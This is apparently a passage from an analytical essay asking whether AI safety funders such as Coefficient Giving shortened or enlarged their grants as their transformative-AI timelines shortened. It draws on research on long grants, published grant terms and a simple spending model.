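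The main difficulty is that HHMI deliberately looks for scientists on the verge of important work, and those it chose had been unusually productive just before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the candidates HHMI narrowly rejected, who would have made the best comparison. The extra failures among HHMI scientists make it less likely that HHMI had simply picked the best people, but its judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to take risks anyway.

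Even if the appointments caused the change, their longer term may not be the reason. Most of these scientists started with five-year appointments, while NIH grants usually lasted three to five years. HHMI also gave them generous budgets, detailed feedback and freedom to change direction. Its first review was lenient, ending only 15.5% of appointments, and scientists who were not renewed received two more years of support. A scientist with a five-year appointment could therefore count on seven years of funding, two more than the grant term indicates.

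HHMI scientists' output exceeded the comparison group's only after four or five years. In the simple model, a funder with a three-year median expects a 31% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived after five years, compared with 71% for a funder with a 10-year median. An AI safety funder that copied the whole HHMI arrangement would give better evidence of a long timeline than one that paid for a five-year PhD.

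Newer evidence from Europe is less encouraging about long grants. In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) studied the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to back high-risk research. ERC grants averaged about five years and €2 million, according to the article's earlier working paper, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). The ERC funded about 4,400 of 43,000 applications between 2007 and 2013.

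Veugelers and colleagues compared how the novelty of researchers' publications changed after they won or failed to win a European Research Council (ERC) grant. Established researchers' work did not become more novel after they won. Early-career winners' work did become more novel relative to that of applicants rejected at the second stage, but partly because the rejected applicants cut back on novel work. The ERC was also less likely to choose applicants with a record of highly novel research, especially early in their careers. A long grant from a funder that wants risky research can therefore go to someone who does little of it.

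In Myers and Tham's survey, tenured professors responded to longer grants, whereas in Europe early-career researchers did. The findings may be compatible. The survey varied only the size and length of a hypothetical grant, while an ERC grant brings prestige and a research team as well as time, and these extra benefits could matter most to people without a secure position.

These studies measure risk and novelty, not how long research takes. A risky experiment on a current AI model might succeed or fail within a month. Novelty and slowness are somewhat connected, because novel papers tend to be less highly cited in their first years, but a funder with a short timeline could still want plenty of risky research as long as it was quick.

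Job security may matter more than the length of any one grant. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that professors' work becomes more novel after tenure but is less often highly successful. The change is gradual and may not be due to tenure itself, but it fits the survey's result for tenured professors. Universities decide who gets tenure, usually without input from AI safety funders. A two-year grant to a tenured professor may support more adventurous research than a five-year grant to a professor whose job is soon up for review.

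## Did grants become shorter or smaller as funders came to expect transformative AI sooner?

Funders differ in their recipients, income and rules as well as their timelines, so the effect of timelines is somewhat easier to see by following a single funder as its timeline changes. Coefficient Giving is the best candidate because it has funded AI safety since 2015 and its leaders have written about timing several times. As they came to expect transformative AI sooner, its grants became much larger, but the announced terms did not become shorter.

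### How the funder's view changed

| Date | Statement | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Holden Karnofsky, co-founder |
| 2024 to January 2026 | AI could soon cause catastrophic harm, for example in the next 15 years | The funder, in its AI governance call |
| Early 2025 | Human-level AI within a decade | Many AI researchers and developers, according to the funder's technical call |
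| Early 2025 | Timelines have "seemingly shortened" | Alexander Berger, chief executive |
| March 2026 | People with short timelines have predicted AI progress better than Berger has | Berger |
| September 2026 | Transformative AI may arrive within the next few years | Many experts, according to the head of AI safety grantmaking, whose own timeline has also shortened |

Karnofsky's estimate and Berger's remark from early 2025 appear in Open Philanthropy's review of its work in 2024. Berger's later view comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

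These statements concern different events, so they don't form a single series of forecasts. AI could cause a catastrophe before it transforms the world, and human-level AI might take years to transform it. Only Karnofsky and the head of AI safety grantmaking gave a timeframe in years for transformative AI itself, and only Karnofsky attached a probability.

If the yearly chance is constant, a 10% chance within 20 years implies a median wait of about 130 years. Karnofsky wrote "at least" 10%, so 130 years is an upper limit. The 2026 statement is harder to convert because an outsider can't tell what probability the funder has in mind. A 10% chance within three years would imply a median of about 20 years, and an even chance would imply three. Either would be a big change from 2016.

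The 15-year figure is probably the least informative, because it was only an example and perhaps nobody thought to revise it. It was still in Coefficient Giving's governance call when the call closed in January 2026, almost a year after Berger wrote that timelines seemed to have shortened.

Berger's letter is the clearest sign that someone in charge changed their mind. Berger spent years on the funder's global health work and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. Berger began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. By March 2026, Berger saw continued fast progress as the default. The letter gives no median estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and the funder still planned to spread its bets across many possible futures.

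### Larger grants with similar terms

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. This growth seems to have come first from more grants and then from bigger ones. In 2025 the technical safety team alone gave $157 million, up from $46 million the year before, through more than 200 grants. They averaged less than $790,000, about the size of an ordinary AI grant in the funder's records from 2024 and early 2025. By September 2026, most of Coefficient's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity, were from that year.

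All but the last of the awards below have published terms. The source for the 2022 award is Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, which reproduces the funder's description of the grant. The center studies how to align AI with human interests.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Annualised size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75m | 3 years | $1.25m |
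| MIRI | February 2020 | $7.7m | 2 years | $3.9m |
| Alignment Research Center | November 2022 | $1.25m | 2 years | $0.6m |
| FAR.AI | April 2024 | $2.16m | 3 years | $0.7m |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11.5m | 2 years | $5.8m |
| FAR.AI | September 2025 | $28.7m | 3 years | $9.6m |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | over $70m | 2 years | over $35m |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68m | 3 years | $22.7m |
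| Resolution | 2026 | up to $160m | Not stated | Unknown |

The terms are two or three years throughout, while the annualised sizes increase greatly. This fits the simple model's prediction that, for work that is useful as it is done, grant length is only weakly linked to timelines, but it doesn't fit the formula for the best project length. With *a* at 1.5 and Karnofsky's minimum estimate, that formula gives a best length of 95 years in 2016, when the funder gave MIRI one year of support.

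Comparing grants to the same organisation removes some of the differences between recipients. FAR.AI's two grants have the same term, but the second is 13 times as large per year. That figure exaggerates the growth, because FAR.AI received several other grants in 2024 and the 2025 award covers more kinds of work. Epoch's grants allow a better comparison. Its new grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years combined, so the earlier support averaged less than $8.5 million a year. The annual amount has therefore grown at least 2.7 times.

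Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. Without a published term, outsiders can't calculate the annual amount. The whole grant spread over three years would be $53 million a year, while the certain part spread over five would be $22 million. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Resolution receives more per year than Redwood or less than Epoch.

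#### The grants nobody announced

Coefficient chose the 2026 examples to show that it was helping strong organisations grow. A six-month grant to one researcher would not have shown that, so the absence of such grants from the announcement is little evidence that Coefficient wasn't making them.

Redwood's and Epoch's grants add up to about $138 million, or 14% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Their average term, weighted by dollars, is 2.5 years, the same as in the sample of AI-related grants from 2024 and early 2025. Suppose the other $862 million all went to one-year grants. The average for the year would be

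($70m × 2 + $68m × 3 + $862m × 1) ÷ $1,000m ≈ 1.2 years

If it all went to three-year grants instead, the average would be 2.9 years. The published terms would look the same whether the average term, weighted by dollars, had halved since early 2025 or become somewhat longer.

Smaller grants don't narrow this range much. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards — Shutdown Problem Contest* lists $75,000 over 18 months, awarded by January 2024, for a contest on designing AI systems that don't avoid being shut down. Two other small or medium-sized grants date from January 2025, when timelines were already shortening, but neither has a published term. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists about $1.04 million for a training programme for engineers, and its *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* lists $161,280 for monthly research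 events. The first grant came six months after the recipient's previous one and the second came 25 months after, so the gaps between grants don't suggest a usual term either.

Open Philanthropy's earlier version of the governance call and the version that closed in January 2026 both include a preference for first grants of one or two years. The preferred term for new grantees therefore did not officially shorten, although this wording may be as out of date as the 15-year figure beside it.

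There is therefore good evidence that some large grantees kept multi-year terms after the funder came to expect transformative AI sooner, but the evidence on whether ordinary grants also kept multi-year terms is poor.

### Did shorter timelines cause the growth?

Coefficient has two reasons for urgency in its AI work, shorter timelines and an expected wave of new philanthropic money. A funder motivated only by the expected money could have made the same grants to Redwood and Epoch.

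The two reasons are hard to separate because AI progress strengthens both. Better AI makes people expect transformative AI sooner and raises the value of AI companies, whose founders and employees may become donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This modelled projection depended in September on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

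AI progress also affected the funder's spending in another way. Berger thinks the funder spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024, and blames trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants. By early 2025, more capable models had made useful safety experiments easier to run, and the technical team concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked good research ideas. A funder that came to believe this would spend more even if its timeline stayed the same.

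#### Global health as a comparison

One way to isolate the effect of timelines is to compare AI safety grants with the same donors' grants to causes they support for other reasons, such as the mostly global health grants that GiveWell recommends.

| Programme | 2024 | 2026 | Approximate growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168m | Over $1bn expected | 6 times |
| Biosecurity | $30m | Over $150m by September | 5 times |
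| GiveWell's recommendations | $87m | $1bn committed | 11 times |

Support for GiveWell's recommendations has grown faster than AI safety funding. By the end of November, Coefficient had funded only $373 million in grants from its 2026 commitment, but that was still more than four times the 2024 total.

In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) explains the increase without mentioning AI timelines. Coefficient again points to the expected wave of giving and the time recipients need to grow. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have also long wanted to give their money away faster.

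The increase was also less temporary than Coefficient first suggested. As EA Funds noted, Coefficient described the rise to $1 billion in July as a one-off surge. Four months later it committed a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. Someone inferring a timeline from these global health commitments would see a funder planning more than two years ahead, even though its AI staff were preparing for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years.

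Global health funding grew elevenfold without short timelines, so AI safety funding could have grown sixfold without them. But the difference between the two growth rates does not measure the effect of timelines, because GiveWell's charities can probably absorb new money more easily. They can buy more mosquito nets, whereas a safety laboratory has to find researchers with rare skills. Coefficient also says its AI and biosecurity work is limited mainly by staff time. Without that limit, its AI spending might have grown faster than its support for GiveWell.

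The comparison would also fail if the donors' AI timeline affected all their giving. In early 2025 Berger said it was an open question whether shorter timelines meant Open Philanthropy should advise Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation to spend significantly faster. The published reasons for the global health increase don't include shorter timelines, but donors who want to spend faster may have more than one reason.

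#### A forecast that changed within months

In the March 2026 letter, Berger described the change in views on AI progress, then warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Some teams planned to spend their time creating organisations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028. By May, a Coefficient grantmaker expected the main donors to give about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, and by September Coefficient was on course to pass that figure.

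Timelines probably did not shorten enough in two months to explain such a large revision. Coefficient worked on speeding up its grantmaking that spring, and the donors were eager to give more, so staff capacity and the donors' offers probably explain more of the change than shorter timelines do. If this guess is right, even a sharp rise in spending may be a poor guide to when a funder's beliefs changed.

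### What else the funder changed

Coefficient now makes decisions faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker investigating it. The Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million 12 days after first talking to the funder, to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's $160 million took six weeks. In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy hoped to decide on ordinary applications within about two months.

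A short timeline gives a funder a reason to hurry, but not a very strong one in the simple model. A month's delay lowers the chance that the work will be in time by about 2% if the median timeline is three years, and by 0.6% if it is 10 years. Faster decisions also let each grantmaker handle more grants, which a funder with too few staff would want on any timeline.

The funder has also put more effort into founding organisations. Through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, it is looking for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. If nobody is doing the work yet, starting an organisation now may be the quickest way to get it done, even though new organisations have to hire people before they can do much.

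To free staff for this, Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance projects on 25 January 2026. It was already short of staff in October 2024, but it responded to a surge in applications then by raising its standards and keeping the call open. On the call's page, Coefficient attributes the closure only to a decision about staff time. A Coefficient grantmaker explained in May 2026 that the AI teams had moved towards creating new grantees as their timelines shortened, because applicants were not filling some critical gaps.

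This is the most direct link between a shorter timeline and a change in grantmaking, and it could make the funder's average term longer. Suppose a funder makes 20 first grants of 18 months and 10 renewals of three years, for an average of two years. If it closes an open call and makes only five of the first grants, the average rises to

(5 × 1.5 + 10 × 3) ÷ 15 = 2.5 years

An observer would conclude that the funder had become more patient, although it had closed the call because it expected transformative AI sooner.

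The team that Coefficient set up in 2025 to plan for short timelines would be a better place to look for an effect. Claire Zabel leads it, and in March 2026 she was still hiring and sorting through possible projects. If the team's grants were shorter than those of the other AI teams, that would be good evidence of an effect, because all the teams work for the same funder under similar rules, but the public database doesn't record which team recommended a grant.

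#### More money for theory

A funder with a short timeline should also avoid research that is slow to become useful. But Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant to an organisation that combines experiments with mathematical theory about alignment, and Tsimerman's institute will recruit mathematicians.

Resolution believes that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. It thinks theory can still help because AI systems can now do some of the theoretical work, and it plans to spend part of its money on running them. Open Philanthropy made the same argument in its 2025 technical call, where it wrote that AI assistants could shorten the wait between a theory and its use. The grants suggest that Open Philanthropy took its own argument seriously. Because AI has become useful for theory, a grant for theory is now weaker evidence that the funder expects a long timeline.

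### Does a large grant mean a short timeline?

If Coefficient's grants grew as its timeline shortened, funders with larger grants might also have shorter timelines. The averages below are based on published totals for 2025, some of which are estimates.

| Funder | Total | Grants | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 226 | $1.8m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 89 | $390,000 |
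| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6m | 234 | $26,000 |

Using Coefficient's own total of $351 million instead of the estimate lowers its average grant to about $1.6 million, though the two totals may not cover the same grants. With either total, its average grant is at least 60 times Manifund's.

These figures mostly reflect the kinds of recipients each funder supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly gives general support to organisations and Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research, yet their averages are almost the same. Manifund supports many individuals and new projects.

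Manifund gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, and Coefficient's grant to Resolution is about 1,100 times as large. The difference comes from three years of growth, the merger and a much bigger plan, and doesn't show that Coefficient expects transformative AI sooner than Manifund does. Four people with budgets from Manifund contributed to the $143,000, so a database could also list it as four grants averaging $36,000.

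#### Why total size can stay the same

A funder with a shorter timeline has a reason to spend faster, which raises a grant's amount per year, and a reason to choose shorter projects, which lowers a grant's total size. An extension of the simple model shows that these two effects on grant size can cancel out completely.

Suppose that doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of value, and that money is worthless once transformative AI arrives. A funder that is not otherwise impatient should then spend a share h of its remaining money each year, where h is the yearly rate at which transformative AI arrives. If it has W dollars and divides its spending equally among n grantees, then

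annualised size = hW ÷ n

best term = (a − 1) ÷ h

total size = annualised size × term = (a − 1)W ÷ n

The last line no longer contains the rate h. These are the first year's figures for a funder with $1 billion, 100 grantees and *a* = 1.5.

| Funder's median | Yearly spending | Annualised size | Term | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $69m | $0.7m | 7.2 years | $5m |
| 3 years | $231m | $2.3m | 2.2 years | $5m |

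The total is $5 million in both cases, although the second funder spends more than three times as fast. If that funder also spread its money over more grantees, each grant would total less than the first funder's. If it kept its terms at seven years because recipients wanted stability, each grant would total more. Total grant size could therefore rise, fall or stay the same as a funder's timeline shortens.

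Annualised size is a better measure than total size because it separates the rate of spending from the length of the commitment. Redwood's and Epoch's grants are nearly equal in total, but Redwood receives at least 50% more per year. A grant that is smaller in total can even be larger per year. Among Manifund's early grants, $7,200 paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, and $25,000 paid for six months of Joseph Bloom's research on how AI models work internally. Bloom's grant was more than three times as large, but Long's came to about $75,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for Bloom's.

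Reported grant totals can also mislead when they omit the grant's duration. Stan's headline gives Redwood's grant as $36 million, but Coefficient announced more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure probably covers about one year.

#### Richer donors

Even annualised grant size depends on how much money the funder has. In the formula hW ÷ n, tripling the funder's wealth, W, has the same effect as cutting the median from nine years to three. AI safety's main donors may have become richer for the same reason that their timelines shortened. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have much of their wealth in assets that depend on AI.

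Chen also asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. If share prices fell because AI progress had stalled, donors would become poorer and their timelines would probably lengthen, so either change could explain smaller grants. If prices fell while AI kept improving at the same speed, W would drop and h would not. A fall in annualised grant size after that kind of crash would suggest that much of the earlier growth had come from donors' wealth.
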